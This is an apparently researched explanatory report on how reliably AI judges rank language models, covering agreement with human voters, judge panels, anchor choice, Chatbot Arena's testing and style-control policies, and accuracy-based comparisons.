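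Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.918 for text and 0.866 for visual work. These correlations compare scores for single pieces of work, not the order of the 32 systems. People also scored 24 pieces of each type, and Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.790 for text and −0.259 for visual work. With so few pieces, the true visual correlation could be slightly positive, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.866. Two AI judges can evidently agree closely about slides and spreadsheets while at least one of them disagrees with people.

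These swaps can't settle whether open judges are as good as closed ones, because nearly all the named judges are closed. One exception is Kimi K2, an open model that *DR3-Eval* tried as a replacement for the judge that checks audio and video. However, *DR3-Eval* reports only an average rho of 0.864 for Kimi K2 and the closed Qwen3-VL-Plus together.

### When a panel of judges helps

Because judges have different biases, a benchmark maker can combine several judges. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the bank Wells Fargo, traces this idea to work from 2024, including Verga and colleagues' proposal to use "juries". Early results suggested that averaging the scores given by several smaller models could beat one larger model at a lower cost.

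Because judges tend to make the same mistakes, a panel averages out fewer errors than its size suggests. It is more useful for diluting bias towards particular systems. Suppose three judges come from three different companies, and each scores its own company's systems 9 points too high. A benchmark that uses only one of these judges gives that company's systems a 9-point advantage over all others. If the benchmark averages all three, each company's systems gain 3 points, so none of the three has an advantage over the other two. But systems from a fourth company, with no judge on the panel, are still at a 3-point disadvantage to theirs.

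The Wells Fargo researchers tested panels on summaries and on answers based on documents. Their ten judges were six open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1, and four closed ones from Anthropic and Google. They compared a plain average of all ten with a method that picks a different panel for each answer. For each judge, they trained a small program to predict whether that judge's score would be close to a person's, based on features such as length, readability and topic. The method then averages the scores of the judges with the best predictions, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

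The table shows Kendall's tau between the judges' scores and people's scores for single answers. Groundedness means the documents support the answer. The names in brackets are datasets.

| Quality judged | Average of all ten | Best single judge | Panel picked for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.58 | 0.63 (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.68 |
| Completeness (ALCE) | 0.38 | 0.40 (GPT-OSS-20B) | 0.47 |
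| Completeness (ASQA) | 0.38 | 0.42 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.54 |
| Completeness (QASPER) | 0.41 | 0.43 (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.44 |

In all four rows, the plain average did worse than the best single judge. A panel that includes weak judges, such as Llama 3.2 3B here, can lose more from their errors than it gains from variety. The best single judge was an open model in three of the four rows, though the differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

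Picking the panel for each answer did best throughout, but it needs human scores. Training the predictors used 60% of the labelled data, and tuning them used another 20%. Only some of what the predictors learned carried over to new kinds of text. Giving each judge a fixed weight is a simpler use of the same labels. This raised tau to 0.65 for groundedness, but for completeness it did worse than the plain average on all three datasets.

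A benchmark maker without human labels can't tell which judge is best, and the best judge changes from task to task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest single judge of whether summaries were grounded but one of the weakest on whether they were complete. A small panel of judges of similar quality from different companies is therefore a reasonable precaution against a bad choice. The Arena-Hard experiment used such a panel, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and together they agreed with voters' ranking better than either did alone. Adding a much weaker third judge for variety could easily have undone the gain.

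### Cost, privacy and retirement

If the best open and closed judges are about equally accurate, practical differences can decide the choice.

Open judges are usually cheaper for large jobs. A team that already has suitable hardware pays for little beyond electricity, which is the only cost included in Gao and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3.1 70B. For judging a few thousand answers, a closed service may be cheaper than renting several graphics processors, because the team pays only for the text it sends.

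A team can also run an open judge without sending data to another company, which matters when the test questions contain medical records or business secrets. The team loses this advantage if it rents the model from an outside service. Confidential data doesn't always rule out a closed judge, though. The tasks in *EnterpriseClawBench* come from company files too sensitive to publish, but the main judge was Claude.

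The strongest practical argument for open judges is that anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can run the same judge years later, while the maker of a closed judge can withdraw it at any time. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5, the best closed judge in *Judge's Verdict*, from its developer service in July 2025, before the study appeared. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the main judge in Zero-shot Benchmarking, in October 2025. A benchmark maker who switches to a new judge must regrade the old answers, because the two judges' scores are not comparable. With 60 systems and 500 questions, that means regrading 30,000 answers, and the ranking could change even though the systems had not changed.

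Using the same weights doesn't guarantee the same scores, because the prompt, the software and the numerical precision also affect them. Ollama, the program that ran Tiwari's judges, usually supplies compressed versions of models, which may not judge exactly as the originals do. A benchmark maker who wants others to reproduce a ranking therefore has to publish these settings along with the judge's name.

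Users of an open judge can also see the probability of every word it could have produced. Gao and colleagues needed these probabilities to turn a judge's digits into finer scores, and some closed services don't provide them. But openness also makes it easier for a developer to train a system against the judge until it scores well without pleasing people any more than before. A closed judge makes this slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it, since the developer can still pay for its verdicts.

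## Ranking 22 recent models with five open judges

Most of the studies that found close agreement between AI judges and voters used systems of widely different quality. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a harder test in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (March 2026). Five open judges ranked 22 systems from 2024 and 2025, and even the best judge ordered only about three-quarters of the pairs the way voters did.

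The 22 models include o3, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Nine come from OpenAI and five from Alibaba's Qwen series. All 22 answered the 750 questions in Arena-Hard 2.0, the successor to the 500-question set used in the earlier studies. The new set has 500 difficult requests, such as programming problems and logic puzzles, and 250 creative writing prompts.

Each judge compared every pair of systems on every question, producing 173,250 verdicts per judge and 866,250 in all. The researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the verdicts into rankings, which they compared with Chatbot Arena's text ranking of 11 September 2025.

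| Judge | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy | Reversed pairs, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.757 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.748 | 53 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.714 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.710 | 61 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.667 | 70 |

The human ranking seems to have covered only 21 of the 22 systems. Twenty-two systems make 231 pairs, and several of these taus are impossible with that many. All of them are possible with 210 pairs, which is the number 21 systems make.

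Within each family, the larger judge does better. GPT-OSS 120B orders ten more pairs correctly than GPT-OSS 20B, and Qwen3 235B orders ten more than Qwen3 8B. Across families, a larger judge isn't always better. DeepSeek-V3 is the largest judge, with 671 billion parameters, but comes second, and GPT-OSS 20B is only one pair behind Qwen3 235B.

Two unrelated rankings of 21 systems have a tau above 0.31 or below −0.31 about one time in twenty, so Qwen3 8B's result is barely distinguishable from chance.

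### Why agreement is lower than in earlier studies

In the earlier studies, the best judges ordered more than 90% of pairs the same way voters did. The number of systems doesn't explain the difference, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.905 on 22 older systems with the first Arena-Hard questions. Weaker judges probably don't explain it either, because GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B are newer and more capable than Qwen2.5 72B, one of the best judges in *JuStRank*.

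The systems here are much closer together than those in *JuStRank*, which ranked systems from Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to Gemma 2B, so most of its pairs were easy. LMArena computes the human ranking with software called *Arena-Rank*. In an example included with the software, based on votes from mid-2025, o3 has a rating of 1,079 and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 1,061. If the scale follows the chess convention, voters would prefer o3 only about 53% of the time. When Gao and colleagues kept only pairs within about 40 points of each other, accuracy fell to about 75%, much the same as here.

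Random error can't be the main problem in this study, although it does make close systems harder to order. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the ranking with samples of 50 to 750 questions. When the judge compared all pairs, average agreement with voters hardly changed as the number of questions grew. Fifteen times as many questions should have averaged out much of any random error. The judges' rankings must therefore differ systematically from the voters', and even a small systematic difference can reverse the order of closely matched systems.

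One possible cause is the mix of questions. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 37% of voters' prompts in mid-2025 were hard and 12% were creative writing. Arena-Hard 2.0 consists of 67% hard prompts and 33% creative writing, so it has none of the ordinary requests that make up much of what voters ask.

Voters also judge longer conversations. About 30% of the votes came after an earlier vote in the same chat, when two new models continued from a previous model's answer. Counting these votes lowered the scores of o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 235B and all the Gemini models, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. All of these models, or close variants, are among the 22 systems.

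When Li and colleagues used all English votes instead of votes on hard prompts, the mismatch in questions lowered accuracy by nearly 4 points, but the gap to be explained here is about 15 points.

Arena had also changed how it computes its ranking. In July 2025 it strengthened its filters, which remove about 10% of votes as repetitive and under 4% because the user tried to find out a model's name. It also adopted an improved weighting scheme, which gives more weight to rare pairings. These changes probably had little effect on the order of the systems. When Arena applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings moved only slightly.

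Style control, which adjusts a ranking for the length and formatting of answers, probably matters more. Arena's text ranking seems to have used it by default by September 2025, since Arena had announced in August that the search ranking would be an exception. The judges' rankings were not adjusted this way. When Arena first introduced the adjustment in 2024, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. If an AI judge rewards long, well-formatted answers and the human ranking corrects for length and formatting, the two rankings will differ even where the judge and the voters have the same preferences.

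The choice of judge alone changed accuracy by 9 points, so the human ranking can't explain all of the disagreement. The systems also included models related to each of the five judges, which may have favoured them. For example, the GPT-OSS judges compared answers from nine other OpenAI models. The number of verdicts shows that each judge compared each pair of answers once, in only one order. Unless the researchers mixed the order evenly, a preference for the first answer would have helped some systems more than others.

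The published results can't show how much each of these causes contributes, but some of them would be easy to test. The researchers have released the judges' verdicts, and Arena has published all its past rankings by category, with and without style control. Anyone could compare the judges' rankings with the September 2025 ranking for hard prompts, or with the ranking without style control. If agreement rose sharply, the choice of human ranking would largely explain the original disagreement. To separate the judges' biases fully from the effect of the questions, people would have to vote on the models' answers to the same 750 questions.

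### Would closed judges do better?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not test any closed judges, though they expect their findings to apply to the best closed judges. No published study appears to have compared human votes with a closed judge's ranking on the same 750 questions.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), the closest test, had four closed judges rank ten systems, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to Claude Opus 4.5, on the 500 questions of the first Arena-Hard. The judges' rankings can be compared with one another, but there is no human ranking to compare them with.

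| Pair of judges | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 |

The closed judges Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rank 13 of the 45 model pairs in opposite orders. One of them must disagree with voters on each of those pairs. At least one judge therefore reverses seven or more pairs, which limits its tau with the human ranking to 0.69.

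Chance explains little of this disagreement. Both judges graded the same answers, and rerunning either judge changed only one or two pairs on average. A flawed length limit may explain more. It cut off some of the systems' longer answers, and the two judges may have treated these unfinished answers differently.

Ayyagari also estimated that, with each of the four judges, the benchmark could not tell apart six or seven of the nine pairs of neighbouring systems, mostly because 500 questions are a small sample. Even with a judge that always gave the same verdict when asked again, five to seven pairs would have remained unresolved.

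Some recent systems are easier to rank. *DR-Arena* (2026), an automated test of AI search agents, reached a Spearman's rho of 0.94 with voters' ranking of six systems, which corresponds to swapping one pair of neighbours. The two best agents were 59 rating points apart, more than three times the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Han and Kim's five closed judges saw the same prompts and answers as the voters, but only two produced rankings close to the voters' ranking. Using the same questions therefore doesn't ensure agreement if the judge is unsuitable.

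### How a strong anchor wastes comparisons

Don-Yehiya and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what happens when a benchmark maker compares every system with one anchor instead of with every other system. Using an anchor cuts the number of verdicts per judge from 173,250 to 15,750. They tried each of the 22 systems as the anchor.

The strongest system, o3, was the worst anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 beat all the other systems on about 500 of the 750 questions, and those questions are of little use for ranking the other systems against each other. A very weak anchor has a similar problem because it loses to all the other systems on many questions.

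The researchers measure this with an anchor's *informativeness*. The judge grades each system against the anchor from −2 (clearly worse) to 2 (clearly better). For each question, they count the pairs of systems that received different grades:

informativeness = pairs with different grades, summed over all questions / (number of questions × number of pairs)

If three systems score −2, −2 and 1 on a question, the question is informative for two of the three pairs, because it separates the third system from each of the other two but doesn't separate the first two from each other.

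With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness was lowest when o3 was the anchor, at about 45%, and next lowest with Llama 4 Maverick, a weak system in this group, at 51%. It was highest with o3 Mini, at 61%, so even with the best anchor, 39% of the comparisons between two systems' grades were ties.

These percentages are somewhat too high because they count the difference between a slight loss and a clear loss as information, while the study's rankings use only wins, ties and losses. If o3 won outright on two-thirds of the questions, at most a third could help to rank the other systems.

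### How many questions an anchor needs

Informativeness affects how many questions it takes to tell two systems apart. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated this for a sign test, which ignores ties and counts how often each system gets the better grade. If system A gets the better grade in a share *p* of the informative comparisons, the number needed is approximately

*n* = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

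The constant 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the risk of declaring A better when the two are equal, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real lead. At *p* = 0.55, the formula gives 617, and dividing this by the anchor's informativeness gives the total number of questions.

| A's share of informative comparisons | Informative comparisons needed | Questions with o3 Mini as anchor | Questions with o3 as anchor |
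|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard 2.0 has 750 questions, which is enough to detect a 60% share with either anchor but too few to detect a 55% share with either. Using the size of the grades as well as their order helps a little. In a simulation with average informativeness, it reduced the number of questions needed to detect a 55% share from 1,143 to 930.

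A better anchor improves what the benchmark can detect by less than one would expect from the totals. With 750 questions, the smallest share it can reliably detect is about 57% with o3 as the anchor and 56% with o3 Mini.

The calculation also assumes the questions are independent. It addresses only which system the judge prefers, so meeting the required sample size doesn't remove a judge's bias.

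### A bad anchor against a bad judge

The next table compares the rankings from anchors with the ranking from all pairs. Each figure is Kendall's tau with the human ranking.

| Judge | All pairs | Average of 22 anchors | Best anchor | o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
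| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

o3 is the worst anchor for all five judges. With GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, comparing everything with o3 instead of comparing all pairs reverses 22 more pairs, which is worse than replacing that judge with Qwen3 8B.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. Depending on the judge, the gap between the best and worst anchor is 0.18 to 0.31 in their summary and 0.16 to 0.30 in their detailed tables. The best judge scores 0.514 and the worst 0.333 in the paper's table, a gap of 0.18, though the paper prints the gap as 1.81.

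That comparison inflates the differences between anchors relative to those between judges, because the gap between best and worst is usually wider among 22 options than among five. The standard deviation depends less on the number of options. It is 0.07 across the five judges and between 0.04 and 0.07 across the anchors, so the anchors vary no more than the judges, and usually less.

The average anchor also does almost as well as a full comparison, with one-eleventh of the verdicts. The largest loss is 0.015, or fewer than two pairs of models. The best anchors beat the full comparison, but nobody could have picked them reliably in advance, because four different systems are the best anchor for at least one judge.

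Weak anchors did little harm to agreement with voters. Using Llama 4 Maverick as the anchor gave a slightly lower tau than the average anchor with two judges and a slightly higher one with the other three. Maverick may not be weak enough to lower agreement. On AlpacaEval, where the researchers ranked 11 systems of more varied quality, the much older Falcon 40B was clearly the worst anchor. The ranking made with it had a tau of 0.60 with the judge's own full ranking, compared with 0.96 for the best anchors. This fits *The Progress Illusion*'s finding that very weak anchors do worst.

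### Choosing an anchor

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding an outside anchor where possible:

- With up to three systems, compare all pairs, which takes no more verdicts than an outside anchor would.
- When one system is the natural point of comparison, such as a newly trained model that is being compared with similar existing ones, use it as the anchor and draw no conclusions about the other pairs.
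- When a full ranking of many systems is necessary, choose an anchor of middling strength, check its informativeness on a small sample and publish that figure with the results.

Ten questions were enough to identify the least informative anchors, and estimates from those questions correlated at 0.86 or higher with the values from the full benchmark. Testing all 22 candidates this way takes only 2,310 verdicts.

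Informativeness is more useful for ruling out a bad anchor than for finding the best one. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness correlates at 0.77 with how well an anchor reproduces the judge's own full ranking, but at 0.64 with how well it reproduces the voters' ranking. Without o3, the correlation for the voters' ranking falls to 0.38. The most informative anchor, o3 Mini, gives a ranking that matches the voters' only about as well as the average anchor's does.

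Adding questions doesn't make up for a bad anchor either. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average anchor matched the full comparison at about 600 questions, but o3 as the anchor still fell far short of it at 750.

An anchor of middling strength also falls below the middle as the systems in a ranking improve. The benchmark maker then has to replace it with a stronger one and compare every older system with the new anchor before the old and new scores are comparable.

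## How the choice of human raters changes the measured agreement

Most of the experiments so far compared judges with one group of people, the voters on Chatbot Arena. The same judge can agree much more or much less with a different group of raters.

### One judge, two panels

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared AI judges with two panels of human raters on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries made by having sixteen systems each summarise the same 100 news articles. A panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had six sizes of Qwen2.5 rate the same summaries, and correlated each judge's scores with each panel's average. The table gives the mean correlation over the four qualities.

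| Judge | Correlation with experts | Correlation with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.133 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.405 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.321 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.484 | 0.053 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.489 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.550 | 0.039 |

Larger judges agree better with the experts, apart from a dip at 3B, but their agreement with the crowdworkers stays close to zero. A researcher who had only the crowdworkers' ratings would conclude that size makes no difference and that all six judges are useless.

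The experts' average predicts the crowd's ratings no better than the 32B judge does, with a mean correlation of about 0.04 for both, so a flaw in the judges does not explain the low agreement. Each crowdworker's scores have a correlation of 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowd's ratings are not random either.

Narayanan found the difference by asking how much of the variation in each panel's ratings comes from the systems:

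η² = variation between the systems' average scores / total variation in scores

η² is 0 if all 16 systems have the same average score, and 1 if the systems differ but each gets the same score for all its summaries. With 16 systems and 1,600 summaries, chance produces an η² of about 0.009. The experts' ratings have an η² of 0.18 to 0.34, depending on the quality being rated, while the crowd's have 0.006 to 0.012, about what chance produces. When Narayanan grouped the summaries by article instead, the crowd's η² was 0.11 to 0.16, against 0.06 expected by chance. The crowdworkers were evidently responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common.

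A ranking of the 16 systems by their crowd ratings would therefore be close to a random order, and no judge could be expected to reproduce it. The 32B judge separates the systems even more sharply than the experts do, with a mean η² of 0.395 against 0.265. (The paper puts the point where the judges overtake the experts between 7B and 14B, but in its table they do so between 3B and 7B.)

The usual check on human ratings misses this problem. Researchers calculate a panel's reliability from how well its members agree with each other. With *R*₁ for the reliability of one rater and *k* raters, the reliability of the panel's average is

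*R*ₖ = *kR*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁)

The panels' reliability on coherence is 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, but raters can agree with each other without measuring the quality of the summaries. If five raters all scored a summary by how interesting the article is, they would agree perfectly without showing which system summarises best. Correcting for noise in the ratings doesn't solve this problem. The standard correction, which divides a correlation by the square root of the panel's reliability, raises the 32B judge's correlation with the crowd on coherence only from 0.030 to 0.033.

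The experts' consistency is also partly due to the rating procedure. They rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. The crowd rated only once and had an alpha of 0.49, so it would have looked more reliable than the experts if they had also stopped after one round.

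The panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, so the study can't show which of the two caused the gap. It used one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt, and it correlated scores for single summaries rather than comparing rankings of systems. Narayanan checked 13 collections of human ratings, and only SummEval allowed this test on single items. The closest evidence on rankings is a 2021 machine translation study by Freitag and colleagues, which Narayanan cites. Professional translators and crowdworkers ranked the translation systems substantially differently, and some automatic measures matched the professionals more closely.

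### How model makers can sway Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena doesn't share the problem with SummEval's crowd ratings, since its votes separated 86% of the pairs of leading systems in the Arena-Hard study. Its critics object mainly to how model makers use it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

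Singh and colleagues object mainly to private testing. A maker could enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, see how each scored, and release only the best. They counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. In April the platform said that the experimental Llama 4 on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", as the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reported. It then added the downloadable version separately.

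Publishing only the highest of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Singh and colleagues entered one model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between the two entries. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a model's maker can benefit from this noise by publishing only the higher score. With intervals of about 21 points either way, the higher of two scores is on average about 6 points too high.

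The two sides disagree about how much a maker can gain from many tests. Singh and colleagues' simulation adds about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That would still raise a model four or five places in the November 2026 ranking, where 34 points separate first place from fifteenth. An AI judge that ranked such a model correctly would lose about 2 percentage points of pairwise accuracy on a set of 22 systems.

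When the versions really differ, choosing the best one takes more than luck. Singh and colleagues also entered in Arena two versions of a 32B model that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. The two scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. LMArena argues that any large gain must come from a better model, and that a benchmark should help makers find their best model. But "better" here means more popular with Arena's voters, so a maker who can choose among dozens of versions can tune a model to these voters without improving it for anyone else.

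Makers also get unequal amounts of data from Arena. Each battle gives a maker another example of what voters ask. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third.

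*The Leaderboard Illusion* tests the effect of training on Arena data by comparing versions of a 7B model trained on three mixtures of examples. As the share of Arena data rose from 0 to 30% and then 70%, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, while its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell slightly. LMArena points out that an AI judge graded the Arena-Hard answers, so the experiment doesn't show a gain in human votes. If training on Arena data raises a model's rank with both the AI judge and human voters, the two rankings may agree partly because developers trained their models for both.

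Retired models cause a different problem, because the votes on them come from the prompts of their time and the mix of prompts has since changed. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. The platform officially listed only 47 models as retired, but it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243. Weighting can correct for how often two models were compared, but it can't supply votes on prompts that a retired model never answered. English-only rankings, which several of the judge studies used, avoid the change in languages but not changes in topic.

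LMArena replied that any model maker may test several versions of a model, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Willison was disappointed that its first responses did not address the main point, that makers can test dozens of models and hide the low scores.

The rules have since changed. In May 2025 LMArena (2025) promised to publish a list of retired models starting in June and all the votes behind its ranking starting in July. It also said that if a maker had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Since September 2025 Arena has marked the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Fresh votes reduce the part of a score that is due to luck, but only gradually if the old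 votes still count. For example, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 earlier ones would reduce an 11-point gain to about 7. Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows makers to test several versions and receive the results privately, so they can still choose the version that voters like best.

### Adjusting the votes for style

Voters also reward presentation, whatever the makers do. Style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced, corrects for this with an extra term in the Bradley-Terry model. With *a* and *b* for the strengths of systems A and B,

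odds that A beats B = (*a* / *b*) × exp(*γz*)

Here *z* is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, and the fit estimates *γ*, the effect of length, together with the strengths. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists, but Arena found length had by far the largest effect.

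Suppose A and B are equally strong but A's answers are twice as long, so *z* is 1/3. If *γ* is 1.2, the odds that A wins a vote are exp(0.4), or about 1.5, which gives A 60% of votes. The unadjusted ranking puts A about 70 points ahead, while the adjusted ranking ties them. A judge that favors long answers will therefore agree better with the unadjusted ranking, and one that ignores length will agree better with the adjusted one. Studies that use different versions of the ranking can find different judges to be best, even if each judge's verdicts are the same in every study.

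The adjustment has a large effect on real rankings. When it was first made in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. Comparing the judge's ranking with the voters' is fairest when researchers adjust both or neither. In the test of 22 recent models, only the voters' ranking seems to have been adjusted.

The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality, because a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question longer and often better. Arena acknowledges that its data can't separate such effects and suggests randomised trials to do so.

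Voters respond to more than length and formatting. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to its statistical model. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With these terms included, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of each answer, so this ranking based on human votes also depended partly on an AI's judgment.

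A single ranking also hides disagreement among voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of voters rank them from *a* down to *f*, and 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the other, ten equal groups have ten different orders, all with *f* in fourth place. Both populations produce the same results for every pair, so a Bradley-Terry model gives both the same ranking, with *f* last. Yet *f* is the favourite of 40% of voters in the first population and of nobody in the second. An AI judge that ranked the models as the first population's minority did would have a Kendall's tau of −1 with the published ranking, although 40% of voters agreed with it completely.

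### Whether comparisons find the more accurate system

People may prefer a system that is wrong more often. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested whether comparing systems' answers can recover their ranking by accuracy. They used five benchmarks with known answers: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, which cover academic knowledge, short factual questions, school mathematics and reasoning. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so systems had to write out their answers. Between 10 and 27 systems answered each benchmark.

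Each AI judge then compared pairs of answers, without being shown the correct answer, and chose the answer it was more confident was right. A Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into a ranking. For comparison, the same judges marked single answers as correct or incorrect. The table gives Kendall's tau between the judges' rankings and the ranking by accuracy, for SimpleQA and averaged over all five benchmarks.

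| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | SimpleQA: comparisons | SimpleQA: single answers | Average: comparisons | Average: single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

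With GPT-OSS 20B as the judge, comparisons reversed only 6% to 9% of system pairs on the four benchmarks other than SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, it still did clearly better than chance, though it could answer almost none of the questions. Remeli and Hardt conclude that comparisons are safer when a judge may be weak, since they beat single verdicts for three of the four weak judges. But on SimpleQA, comparisons by Phi-4 and Gemma had taus of only 0.16 and 0.24, which could easily be chance with 11 systems.

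The systems were also fairly easy to rank, because the researchers had removed some so that no two were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. When the close ones were restored on GSM8K, tau fell only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.82, though the set still covered a wide range of ability.

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide between them. A ranking from these pairs alone still had a tau of 0.68. Part of the reason is what Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a system keeps repeating itself after giving its final answer. Less accurate systems do this more often, so a judge that penalizes echo tends to favour the more accurate system.

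Adding echo to answers that had none changed o3's verdicts. On 500 pairs, o3 originally chose the first answer 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when echo was added to the first answer and rose to 81% when it was added to the second. The effect almost disappeared in the 108 pairs where exactly one answer was right. A preference about presentation can therefore improve a ranking if better systems also present their answers better. Penalizing echo may not help rank today's leading models, though, because echo is a crude flaw. On BIG-Bench Hard, it appeared in 98% of Qwen3 0.6B's answers and none of GPT-4o's.

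Adjusting for length, formatting and the judge's own model family barely changed the rankings. Style could still matter a lot on Chatbot Arena, because all the preferences in this study came from AI judges told to look for the correct answer. Arena's visitors get no such instruction, and most of their prompts have no answer key.

### When the judge may be right

A strong judge may disagree with voters because it detects errors that they miss. Suppose system A makes a subtle factual error in 20% of its answers and system B in 10%, independently of each other. Apart from errors, people prefer A's answers 55% of the time, so voters who miss every error give A 55% of their votes. A judge with the same preferences that detects every error, and always picks the error-free answer when only one answer has an error, picks A only 48.7% of the time. It therefore ranks B first, and the usual measures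 count this as a mistake.

Voters may well miss many errors. Surge AI argues that Arena's users don't check facts and often decide within seconds, though the company sells human annotation and so benefits from that claim. Missed errors might also explain why Han and Kim's two larger Claude judges agreed less with voters than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. But bias could produce the same pattern, so a benchmark maker shouldn't assume that a judge is right just because it is a more capable model.

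Questions with known answers offer the most direct test of whether an AI judge catches errors that voters miss. Voters and the judge would compare the same answers, and researchers would look only at pairs where exactly one answer is right and the judge and the voters disagree. If the judge chose the right answer in 160 of 200 such pairs, it is catching errors that voters miss. If it did so in only 100, something else explains the disagreement.

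For open-ended prompts, researchers could alter the answers, as Remeli and Hardt did with echo. They could insert a factual error into one of two identical answers and check whether the judge and the voters choose the correct version. They could also pad an answer without adding information. A judge that chooses the padded version is biased towards length.

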